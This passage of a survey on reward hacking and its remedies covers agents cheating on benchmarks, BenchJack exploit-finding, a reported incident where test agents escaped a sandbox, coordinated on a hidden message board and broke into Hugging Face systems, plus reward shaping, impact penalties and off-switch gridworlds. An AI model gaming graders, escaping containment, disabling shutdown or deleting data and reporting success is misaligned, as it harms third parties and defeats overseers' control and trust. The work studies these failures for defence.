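Letting agents end the task by asking for human help worked better for some models. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, with only a small loss on the original benchmark. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It gives agents an honest alternative but leaves every exploit in place, so it works by influencing whether the agent chooses to cheat. That may be why its effect depends so much on the model.

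Allowing several submissions with feedback involves a similar tradeoff. On average across all the models, it raised honest success from 80 to 83 percent and cheating from 33 to 38 percent.

### Exploits that nobody has listed

All of these experiments measure exploits that the researchers could recognise. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted the exploits themselves so that they could recognise them. Their agents played 21 text games and could browse a mock file system, which might contain the solution, a bug in the game's code or the opponent's private instructions. Software recorded each use of a planted exploit, so the measurement needed no human or model judge.

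Twelve models used a planted exploit in 17.2 percent of runs on average, but the rate varied widely. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution, yet it exploited bugs in 28 percent of the runs that offered one. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 percent of the relevant runs. A model's good behaviour around one kind of loophole is therefore a poor reason to leave another kind open. As in Thaman's study, harder tasks generally led to more exploits, and telling the agents not to hack reduced the rate, but not to zero.

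Roth and colleagues probably overcount exploits somewhat, because they count opening the hidden solution as an exploit even if the agent was only looking around and didn't use what it found. Their method also can't measure exploits they didn't plant, but this matters little in their games, where the agent has only the game's moves and eight file commands.

Older reinforcement learning environments offered similar control. A grid of 36 squares with four possible moves has 144 combinations of square and move, and a designer could check every one. Simulators can still contain exploitable bugs. Zhong and colleagues recall a 1998 paper in which an evolutionary algorithm learned to land simulated aircraft by producing a force so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded it as zero. But correcting the arithmetic removes that exploit permanently, and the algorithm can't look for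 another outside the simulator.

A language-model agent with a command line can write and run any program. Nobody can list everything those programs might do, or every flaw in the software they can reach. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to look for ways of scoring well on a benchmark without doing the tasks. In ten popular benchmarks for agents, BenchJack found 219 flaws that the designers had overlooked, and on most of the ten it produced exploits that scored almost perfectly without solving anything.

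BenchJack can also help repair benchmarks. Alternating between finding flaws and patching them reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100 percent to under 10 percent on four benchmarks that had no fatal design flaw. Two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, were free of known exploits after at most three rounds. Many loopholes therefore survive only because nobody has looked for them. However, a clean result means that BenchJack's own agents found no more flaws, and a stronger agent might still find some.

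Designers will usually close the easy exploits and miss some difficult ones. It isn't clear whether agents would then turn to honest work or search harder for an exploit. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, from trivial to hard, that could help answer this for models in training. EleutherAI poses the question but hasn't yet reported a result.

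### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents broke out of their test environment while OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The test used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must break into software through a given weakness. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

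According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet through the service that supplied their software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and the next day connected it with the break-in.

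Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, visited OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share took part, but anything one agent discovered was quickly available to all the others on the board.

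The agents were trying to game the evaluation. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any of their tasks. They didn't just submit these answers, because they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never put such a check in place, and the answers the agents already had would have passed. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online.

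This complicates the case for strict grading. These agents believed the grader would catch a simple exploit, but instead of returning to honest work, they looked for a more elaborate exploit, and their search led them into another company's systems. But honest work may not have been possible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Removing the broken tasks would probably have done more to prevent the attack than adding another check to the grader. An honest exit of the kind that Zhong and colleagues tested might also have helped, though nobody has tried it in this setting.

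METR's investigation concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July and didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs. To analyse around 1,300 very long transcripts, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had removed some of the restraints that apply in its products, so the incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary agents would try to escape. It does show that isolation depends on software, which can have flaws of its own.

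### Keeping pace with capability

Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns unless evaluators keep improving it as models improve. After the incident, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) raised the same doubt about the companies' test environments. Events earlier that month support that doubt. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the package service. The company took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave messages for one another and reached the internet again.

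However, one episode with two models can't establish a general trend. A proper test would run successive generations of models in the same hardened environment. Thaman reports the hardened exploit rate only as an average over all models, which doesn't show whether the more capable ones kept more of their exploits.

General capability may also be the wrong thing to watch. In Thaman's study, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate and used no exploits on the standard tasks, while o3 was almost as successful and used them in 11.8 percent of cases. Hardening has to keep up with agents that are both good at finding exploits and inclined to use them. Training in environments with loopholes can produce such agents. OpenAI found that this kind of probing had earned reward and become more frequent while it was training the research model.

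Defenders can use capable models too, as with BenchJack, and OpenAI now plans to have AI agents continuously attack its own research systems. But a defender has to close every route, while an agent needs only one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. That risk looks negligible in a single run, but if 20,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86 percent. If the agents share a message board, the rest can then learn how. An average exploit rate, like Thaman's 0.8 percent, is a reasonable guide to how far one can trust a benchmark score, but not to containment, which can fail if a single agent succeeds.

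OpenAI's report recommends using several independent controls and not assuming that any of them is fully robust. If an agent has to defeat three barriers and has a 1 in 100 chance at each, its chance of getting out is 1 in a million, provided the barriers are independent. The package service broke that independence because agents needed it for legitimate work and could also use it to get around the network controls, which were supposed to hold even if a sandbox failed.

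Where designers have a choice, removing an exploit is more durable than guarding against it, because removal depends much less on keeping pace with better models. A better model may defeat the software that locks an answer file. If the file isn't anywhere the agent can reach, a better model still can't read it, although it may work out the contents, as the ExploitGym agents did.

Designers often cannot block an exploit without also blocking an action that the job requires. An agent that writes software must be able to write code for special cases, and a customer service agent must be able to decide when to send a rating form. In experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, agents gamed their ratings by withholding the form from angry customers. Locking files would not prevent this. A rule that sends the form to everyone would, but it would also take the decision away from the agent.

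## Reward shaping

Reward shaping gives an agent extra reward for progress. An agent that earns reward only at the end of a long task will seldom earn any by trial and error, so the training algorithm has few successes to reinforce. Smaller rewards along the way help the agent start learning. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed building complex behaviour in animals out of simple steps.

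### The bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

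The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the problem with four positions in a row that lead to a goal. Each step along the row loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If a designer adds 3 points for every step forward, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so a round trip earns 1 point. With no time limit, an agent always does better by making one more round trip before it finishes.

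Subtracting 3 points for every step back fixes this. A round trip then loses the agent 2 points, as it did before the bonus, and the agent again does best by going straight to the goal.

### Why the best policy stays the same

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

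F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Klassen's example γ is 1 and the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9.

The extra rewards over a whole run form a telescoping sum, in which neighbouring terms cancel. With γ = 1 and a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the sum is

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

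Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, whatever the agent did in between. The same holds with discounting. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from every policy's expected total reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

The formal proof starts from Q(s, a), the most reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Potential-based shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the actions keep their order. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may make a worse policy score highest.

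*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that when runs have a finite length, the only requirement on the potential is that it be zero at the end of the run. Designers can easily overlook this requirement. An inaccurate potential may slow learning down, but it can't make the wrong policy optimal.

### Shaping on the invented test suite

In the test-suite example, an honest partial repair passes 60% of the tests and a gamed solution passes all of them. Suppose no tests pass at the start, the final reward is the share of tests passed, and Φ is the share passing at any moment. The table compares shaping based on Φ with a naive bonus that rewards every gain in tests passed and ignores every loss.

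| Run | Final reward alone | With naive bonus | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest partial repair | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| The same repair, then breaking and restoring three tests in ten, five times | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Gaming the tests | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

With the naive bonus, breaking and restoring tests earns the most reward. Potential-based shaping removes that gain, but gaming the tests still earns 0.4 more than the honest repair, the same gap as without shaping. If the designer forgot to reset the potential at the end, the gap would grow to 0.8.

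Choosing a better potential wouldn't help. Even if the designer could measure the true value and used it as Φ, the honest run would collect 0.6 in shaping reward along the way and lose it again at the end, while the gamed run would collect none. The final rewards would still be 0.6 for the honest run and 1.0 for the gamed run. Potential-based shaping stops an agent from gaming the shaping reward, but it can't correct a proxy score that is already higher for the exploit.

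Reward shaping can affect which behaviour a learner finds first. The models that Çağatan and Zhao trained on the boat race settled into a loop without trying a full lap, even though laps gave about as much reward. A potential that rose with progress round the track might have led them to try one. On a task scored by a test suite, however, using the share of tests passed as the potential, Φ, could help the learner find the exploit sooner. Code that recognises the test inputs can raise Φ from 0 to 1.0 in one step, whereas real fixes raise it gradually.

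### Capped and rescaled scores

To make an honest repair the best policy, a designer has to change what the reward favours, and the theorem does not cover such changes. Some common kinds of shaping in language-model training make changes of this kind. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of transforming a reward model's scores before training on them. They argue that very high scores can stop reflecting the quality of a response, so a policy should gain little from pushing them higher.

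Their own method, Preference as Reward, uses

r_RL = sigmoid(r − r_ref)

where r is the score of the policy's response and r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A response that scores the same as the reference earns 0.5, a lead of 2 points earns 0.88, and a lead of 5 earns 0.993. Raising the lead from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.01.

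This transformation keeps the order of any two responses to a prompt, but it can reverse the order of two policies. Suppose one policy always scores 3 points above the reference, and another scores 10 above it half the time and 2 below it the other half. The second policy has the higher average margin, 4 points to 3, but after the transformation the first policy averages 0.95 and the second 0.56.

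Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with each method and had DeepSeek-V3 compare its responses with those the model gave before reinforcement learning. The trained model's length-adjusted win rate was 0.1 percent with raw scores, 70.8 percent with Preference as Reward, and 67.0 percent with scores rescaled between the lowest and highest so far.

Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average had no effect, with a win rate of zero, probably because the average rises as the policy finds higher scores, which raises the ceiling too. A fixed ceiling did reduce gaming in a separate test.

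Only part of these large differences comes from removing an incentive to game. The training algorithm, PPO, uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make the critic unstable. Shaping helped less with an algorithm that has no separate critic. It also did little to improve the best version of the model reached during training. It mainly kept the model good for longer, so the exact stopping point mattered less. In a second round of experiments, one of the four models, Qwen3-4B, didn't collapse even with raw scores.

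All of this work used dialogue data. Test suites are different because their scores have a maximum, and a gamed solution already reaches it. Capping the reward at 0.6 would give a gamed solution no more reward than an honest partial repair, but it would also limit a complete honest repair to the same reward.

### Rewards for individual steps

Another common approach is to score each step of a model's reasoning with a second model. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that models trained on these scores produced nonsensical text or unnecessary steps. In experiments with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, limiting both the step rewards and their total reduced the problem.

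When step scores are summed, an agent can raise its total reward by padding its run with extra steps. If every good step earns 0.8, five steps earn 4.0 and ten earn 8.0. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes work that identified this summing as a primary cause of gaming with step-level rewards. Replacing the sum with the minimum of the future rewards substantially reduced the gaming. Under that rule, five steps and ten steps both earn 0.8, so padding doesn't increase the reward.

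Rewarding only the change in score from one step to the next also removes the incentive to pad, because the intermediate scores cancel when the changes are added up. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) finds that, for language models, the shaping rewards over a complete response reduce to a bonus for the final response. Unless something cancels that bonus, it still favours some responses over others, so a model could learn to game whatever produces the final score.

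Language models now also write reward functions. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that two such systems, Text2Reward and Eureka, are not covered by the theorem, so a bad reward from the model can change which policy is best. It recommends having the model supply only the potential. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), one-time bonuses for milestones avoid the repeated accumulation that favours longer runs, but they can still change which run scores best.

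### Shaping for agents that use tools

Agents can satisfy a procedural requirement without doing the work it is meant to ensure. Wang and colleagues describe agents that call a search tool and then guess the answer from what they already know. The researchers list rewarding individual, verified tool calls as one remedy, but an agent may learn to game those rewards too.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses some training rewards that depend on a language-model judge. One requirement is that the agent try repeatedly to fix a fault, and an agent could mislead the judge by running the same test command several times. To discourage this, each tool call also receives a reward of −1 if it matches a listed bad pattern, such as consecutive repetition or a command that does nothing, and 0 otherwise. Since this reward is never positive, an agent can't gain from it by adding steps. The paper reports that it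 largely prevents the most common exploits, though an agent might still find a bad pattern that isn't on the list.

*PGPO* (2026) is one of two other papers from 2026 that use the potential-based idea more directly. It estimates potentials from statistics on groups of runs and uses the differences between potentials to assign credit to steps in a long task. If those statistics reflect a flawed final score, steps that lead to an exploit will earn credit as readily as legitimate ones.

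*HarnessMDP* (2026) trains a policy to control an agent's harness, the software around a language model whose weights stay frozen. It proves a version of the invariance theorem for runs of fixed length, but its experiments set every potential to zero and reward only the quality of the final result. The policy therefore has no progress bonuses to game, but its reward depends entirely on the final grader.

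### Changing the specification that the agent reads

A shaping reward has no effect at run time because the agent is not being trained. Showing the agent a progress score instead could start one of the feedback loops described earlier. The closest equivalent to shaping is changing the written specification in the agent's context.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested two such changes. One gave the agent an acceptable way to give up in the three settings where the task was impossible to complete properly. In the data entry setting, they told the agent to leave out any task it could not do. The checking script gives no credit unless all the answers are present, so an agent that obeyed would fail the check. Even so, the exploit rate fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 percent. Agents will often forgo a score when the prompt offers a clear alternative.

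The option worked less well in the two coding settings, where a model could end the session instead of satisfying a false test. Across all three settings, exploit rates fell sharply for the OpenAI and xAI models but stayed level or rose slightly for the other models. Zhong and colleagues saw a similar split between models when they let agents ask for human help.

The other change was an instruction not to use the exploit in each setting. The customer service agent, for example, had to share the rating link however the conversation went. Across all eight settings, this lowered the exploit rate of every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. The improvement was again small in the coding settings.

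In the sales setting, gaming dropped to nearly zero, although clearer rules may explain part of the drop. The ordinary prompt made the sales quota the top priority and told the agent only to avoid large discounts and a product that would soon be discontinued. The stricter prompt prohibited both and added rules against logging unconfirmed sales or a colleague's sales, which the ordinary prompt had not prohibited.

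Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect these instructions to work less well in real use, because designers won't know all the possible exploits in advance. A more general warning can cover exploits nobody has listed, but it may be weaker. Prasad and colleagues tried a general rule against shortcuts, and it had little effect.

### Letting the model repair its specification

Gallego tried to avoid this difficulty by having the model find the flaw itself. In Specification Self-Correction, the model answers a task under a flawed specification and explains why its answer is good by those rules. It then rewrites the specification, with the answer and explanation still in its context. Finally, it repeats the task under the new version. The weights don't change, and users can keep the revised specification for similar tasks.

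Overall, models gamed the flawed specifications in 50 to 70 percent of cases, and the procedure cut this by over 90 percent. In the writing experiments, Gallego hid code in the scoring rubric that would give a perfect score to any text containing an arbitrary word. Five models used the word in 59 percent of their first answers on average, and in 3.2 percent after rewriting the rubric. Just telling them not to game the rubric reduced the average only to about 42 percent. Writing quality, as judged by another model, stayed the same or improved.

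Gallego also planted misleading notes in the instruction files of two coding agents. One note claimed that an internal benchmark measured whether the agent ended every text with a question. The agents followed the notes in 63 and 75 percent of tasks, and in none after rewriting the files. But each agent had only eight tasks, and zero out of eight is compatible with a true rate of up to about 30 percent.

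The planted flaws were also unusually easy to remove. The hidden code in the published writing example is labelled "INTERNAL, do NOT release this", and the rewriting prompt requested a rubric for use with other language models. A model could have left the code out because of its label, without recognising it as a flaw. Gallego acknowledges that real specifications usually go wrong in subtler ways. For example, a rubric that gives too much weight to length has no inserted passage to delete.

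### Why the theorem does not carry over

The theorem of Ng and colleagues does not cover prompt changes, although these resemble shaping in trying to guide an agent by adjusting its specification. The theorem applies to numerical rewards that add up over a run, with policies ranked by their expected total. A new sentence in a prompt adds no term to that total, so there are no shaping terms to cancel out. The sentence changes the context, and therefore the probability of each action, by an amount that only experiments can determine.

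Potential-based shaping is safe because it can't change which policy is best, but designers edit prompts to change what the agent does, and an edit may change the wrong thing. Some models gamed slightly more when offered a way to give up, and a model that rewrites its own instructions could delete a requirement that the user cares about. Rewriting the instructions also doesn't change the grader, so the exploit stays available.

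## Impact penalties

An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward when it changes the world more than its task requires. Unlike KL regularization, the penalty depends only on what happens to the world. The designer doesn't have to list which changes the agent should avoid.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the aim with two tasks. In one, an agent that has to cross a room quickly might break a vase on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. Both changes are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible changes would save the vase but rule out the omelette. A penalty can save the vase and still permit the omelette, because it can outweigh the little time gained by breaking the vase but not the large reward for the omelette.

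At each step, the agent receives

r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent's action led to, and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β is the weight of the penalty. The designer has to choose a measure and a baseline, and a bad choice of either gives the agent new reasons to misbehave.

### Two measures of impact

A simple measure of impact is whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. Any irreversible change then brings the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

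Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, takes account of the size of the change:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every possible state x, and |S| is the number of those states. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. It is 1 if the agent is already in x, falls as the number of steps needed to reach x increases, and is 0 if the agent can never reach x. Because of the max, the penalty counts only states that have become harder to reach.

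In a room where only three vases can change, and each is either whole or broken, there would be eight possible states. All eight are reachable while the vases are whole. If distance is ignored, breaking one vase makes four states unreachable, which gives a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all three makes seven unreachable, which gives 0.875. The simpler measure would give 1 in both cases.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to the reward for the task. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

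Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is defined like the Q in the shaping theorem, but for auxiliary reward i, a goal the agent isn't pursuing. The baseline action a₀ is usually doing nothing, so Qᵢ(s, a₀) is what the agent could still achieve after waiting for one step. The difference is the action's effect on the agent's ability to achieve goal i. The vertical bars make gains and losses count equally, and the sum adds the effects on all the goals.

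Turner and colleagues usually divide this sum by the total of the Qᵢ(s, a₀), so that the scale of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter. They then multiply the result by a weight λ. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent waits, and breaking a vase reduces the first to 0 without affecting the second. The sum is 10, which becomes 0.5 after division by 20. With λ = 0.67, their default setting, breaking the vase reduces the agent's reward by about 0.34.

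Penalising an agent for becoming more able to achieve something is meant to discourage it from disabling its off-switch. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve nothing afterwards, so disabling the switch raises its Q-values. A penalty on losses alone would not count that increase. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making desirable changes.

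### Choosing a baseline

The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. But the world also changes in ways the agent doesn't cause, and this baseline gives the agent an incentive to prevent those changes. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because the customer would otherwise eat it and make the starting state unreachable.

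Another option is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. In that case the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In a second gridworld, however, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and incurs a penalty for as long as it survives. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

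Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing for just that step, given everything the agent has already done. The agent therefore receives only one penalty for saving the vase, at the same time as the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue.

Comparing single steps can miss delayed effects, though. In another of their gridworlds, the agent is shut down unless it disables the off-switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is running, with a discount factor γ of 0.996. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 250. Waiting for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next one. The penalty is therefore only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. This can be corrected by simulating several further steps of inaction after each choice and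 comparing the outcomes.

Doing nothing isn't always cautious. A software agent that stops halfway through moving a database could do more harm than one that finishes. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. If the penalty is measured against doing nothing, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but this kind of baseline has to be defined separately for each task.

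### What the gridworlds showed

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds, each with a side effect that the visible reward does not account for. They compared it with an agent with no penalty and with the original form of relative reachability, which used as its baseline the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start.

| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
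|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Relative reachability failed the off-switch test because it does not penalize gains, and the vase test because of its baseline. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalized gains. The results are therefore better evidence about the effects of those two choices than about which measure is better.

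The auxiliary rewards were random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. This is the most encouraging result for using the method against unforeseen exploits, because the designer never specified what counted as damage. A crate stuck in a corner interferes with so many goals that even a small random set is likely to include some that it affects.

The agent also never finished its task when the penalty's weight, λ, was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the run and made all auxiliary reward unattainable, so the scaled penalty for finishing was 1 and the net reward was 1 − λ. The version that passed all five tests had a perfect simulator of its world. A version that learned without a simulator disabled the off-switch because it compared only single steps.

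### Why an open computer is harder

Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues consider intractable in anything more complex than a gridworld. A folder of 1,000 files, each either present or deleted, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Attainable utility preservation avoids these comparisons but needs a Q-function for every auxiliary reward. The agent without a simulator trained for 6,000 episodes on a small grid to learn these functions.

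Limited visibility is another obstacle. Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that impact measures depend on observing the state of the environment, and that nobody can fully observe the open environments in which advanced agents work. If an agent sends an email, it can't see most of the consequences, and it can't observe what would have happened if it hadn't sent the email.

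A designer can make the problem manageable by tracking only a short list of components. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines a side effect as a change, compared with doing nothing, to a listed component such as a database, a financial ledger or a message to a third party. The change counts only if the agent can't freely and immediately reverse it. But someone has to write the list, and it probably wouldn't cover edits to the agent's own draft code.

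### Moving the penalty to run time

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the Q-values with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models, simple rules or anything else that produces a number. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, keeps the agent's weights fixed and applies the penalty to the choice between candidate actions, so the penalty doesn't depend on anything the model learned in training.

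At each step, the agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U(s, a). The candidates always include a baseline action a₀. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λₜ Δ(s, a), where Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here qᵢ(s, a) is overseer i's score for the action, so Δ adds up how differently each overseer rates the action and the baseline. Ties go to the baseline.

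The weight λ changes after every action:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

The loss ℓₜ is 1 for a full violation and 0 for none, α is the violation rate the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.10, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean action lowers it by 0.01, so nine clean actions cancel one violation.

Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions, the average loss is at most

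α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the baseline. The proof is short. Adding up the updates shows that the total loss in excess of the target equals the overall rise in λ divided by η. That rise has a limit, because once λ reaches λ̄ the system chooses only the baseline, which causes no violations, and λ starts to fall. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary has chosen.

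The guarantee assumes finitely many states and actions, a baseline that never causes a violation, and a penalty above zero for every action other than the baseline. It also assumes that the system observes the loss after each action. A bounded delay or random error in these observations weakens the guarantee only slightly, but a systematic error is more serious. If a monitor catches half of all violations, the system can hold the detected rate at 10 percent while the true rate is 20 percent. Each exploit the monitor misses counts as a clean action and makes the system less cautious.

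### Text games and software patches

Overman and Bayati tested the method on a text adventure, *Hero of Kendrickstone*, in which an agent can often do better by lying, stealing or causing harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for qualities such as honesty and fairness. Adding the penalty, with a target of 10 percent, lowered the violation rate from 21.5 to 10.9 percent and the average reward from 54.0 to 49.0.

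| Setting | Violations (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5 | 54.0 |
| 15% target | 12.7 | 55.5 |
| 10% target | 10.9 | 49.0 |
| 5% target | 6.2 | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline | 0.0 | 35.0 |

Each setting had ten runs of 100 steps, and the difference in reward between no penalty and the 10 percent target is within the reported uncertainty. The violation rates came close to their targets sooner than the theory guarantees. For example, if λ̄ were 1, the bound after 100 steps at the 10 percent target would be 21 percent, hardly better than having no penalty.

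The test favoured the method by using a baseline that was safe by definition. Separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations for every available action, and the baseline was the action with the fewest. It therefore had no avoidable violations, which were the only kind the test scored. A designer who could count violations that reliably on an agent's real work could simply prohibit them.

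In a second experiment, a coding agent had secret instructions to insert a vulnerability into about half of its most thorough patches. With tighter targets, the system let through fewer vulnerable patches but also solved fewer tasks. The baseline was a patch the agent had written in at most four turns, so being more cautious often meant submitting less thorough work.

### Putting a price on side effects

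Stating the penalty for a side effect is simpler than calculating it, and language models respond to stated penalties. In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models drove tractors to harvest a field. Hitting a rock carried a penalty of 10 units of fuel, and the models avoided nearly all of the rocks. Driving over an animal carried no penalty, while going around it usually took 2 units of fuel. When the instructions didn't mention morality, all six reasoning models in that comparison drove over more than 84 percent of the animals. The models could steer around obstacles, so their behavior depended on whether the damage carried a fuel penalty.

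*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested an explicit penalty on agents that did favours for one team at the expense of an absent one. Among favours designed as traps, the share that caused harm fell from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5 percent of favours instead of 77.5 percent. That is a fairly good trade-off, but the penalty targeted a kind of harm the researchers had already identified.

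### Recognising irreversible tool calls

A narrower approach stops an agent only before irreversible actions. This works if the agent, or the software around it, recognises such actions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which the agent showed no sign of recognising them. Gemini 3 Flash received instructions to archive a file first and later delete everything in the documents folder. It carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, destroyed the archive it had just made, and reported success.

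*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) studied whether small open models could learn to ask the user before making destructive tool calls. It labelled each tool as pure calculation, reading, writing or destructive, according to its consequences. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients may already have read it. Before training, Qwen3-4B made 94 destructive calls without the user's confirmation in 498 office tasks, even though its instructions required it to ask. Training on correct examples eliminated such unconfirmed calls in the same kinds of task.

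The habit did not carry over well to new tools. On 547 shopping tasks, the original model made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls, while two trained versions made 24 and 37. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the models had attached the habit to the names of the tools they trained on. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions and varying some tool names in training reduced the 24 calls to 19, which was not a significant improvement. All the models had about 4 billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not apply to frontier agents.

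*POLAR* (2026) treats reversibility as a matter of degree, scoring each tool call by how far another call could undo it. A call keeps its full weight if another call can exactly reverse it, loses part of that weight if another call can only compensate for its effects, and scores zero if it irreversibly uses something up.

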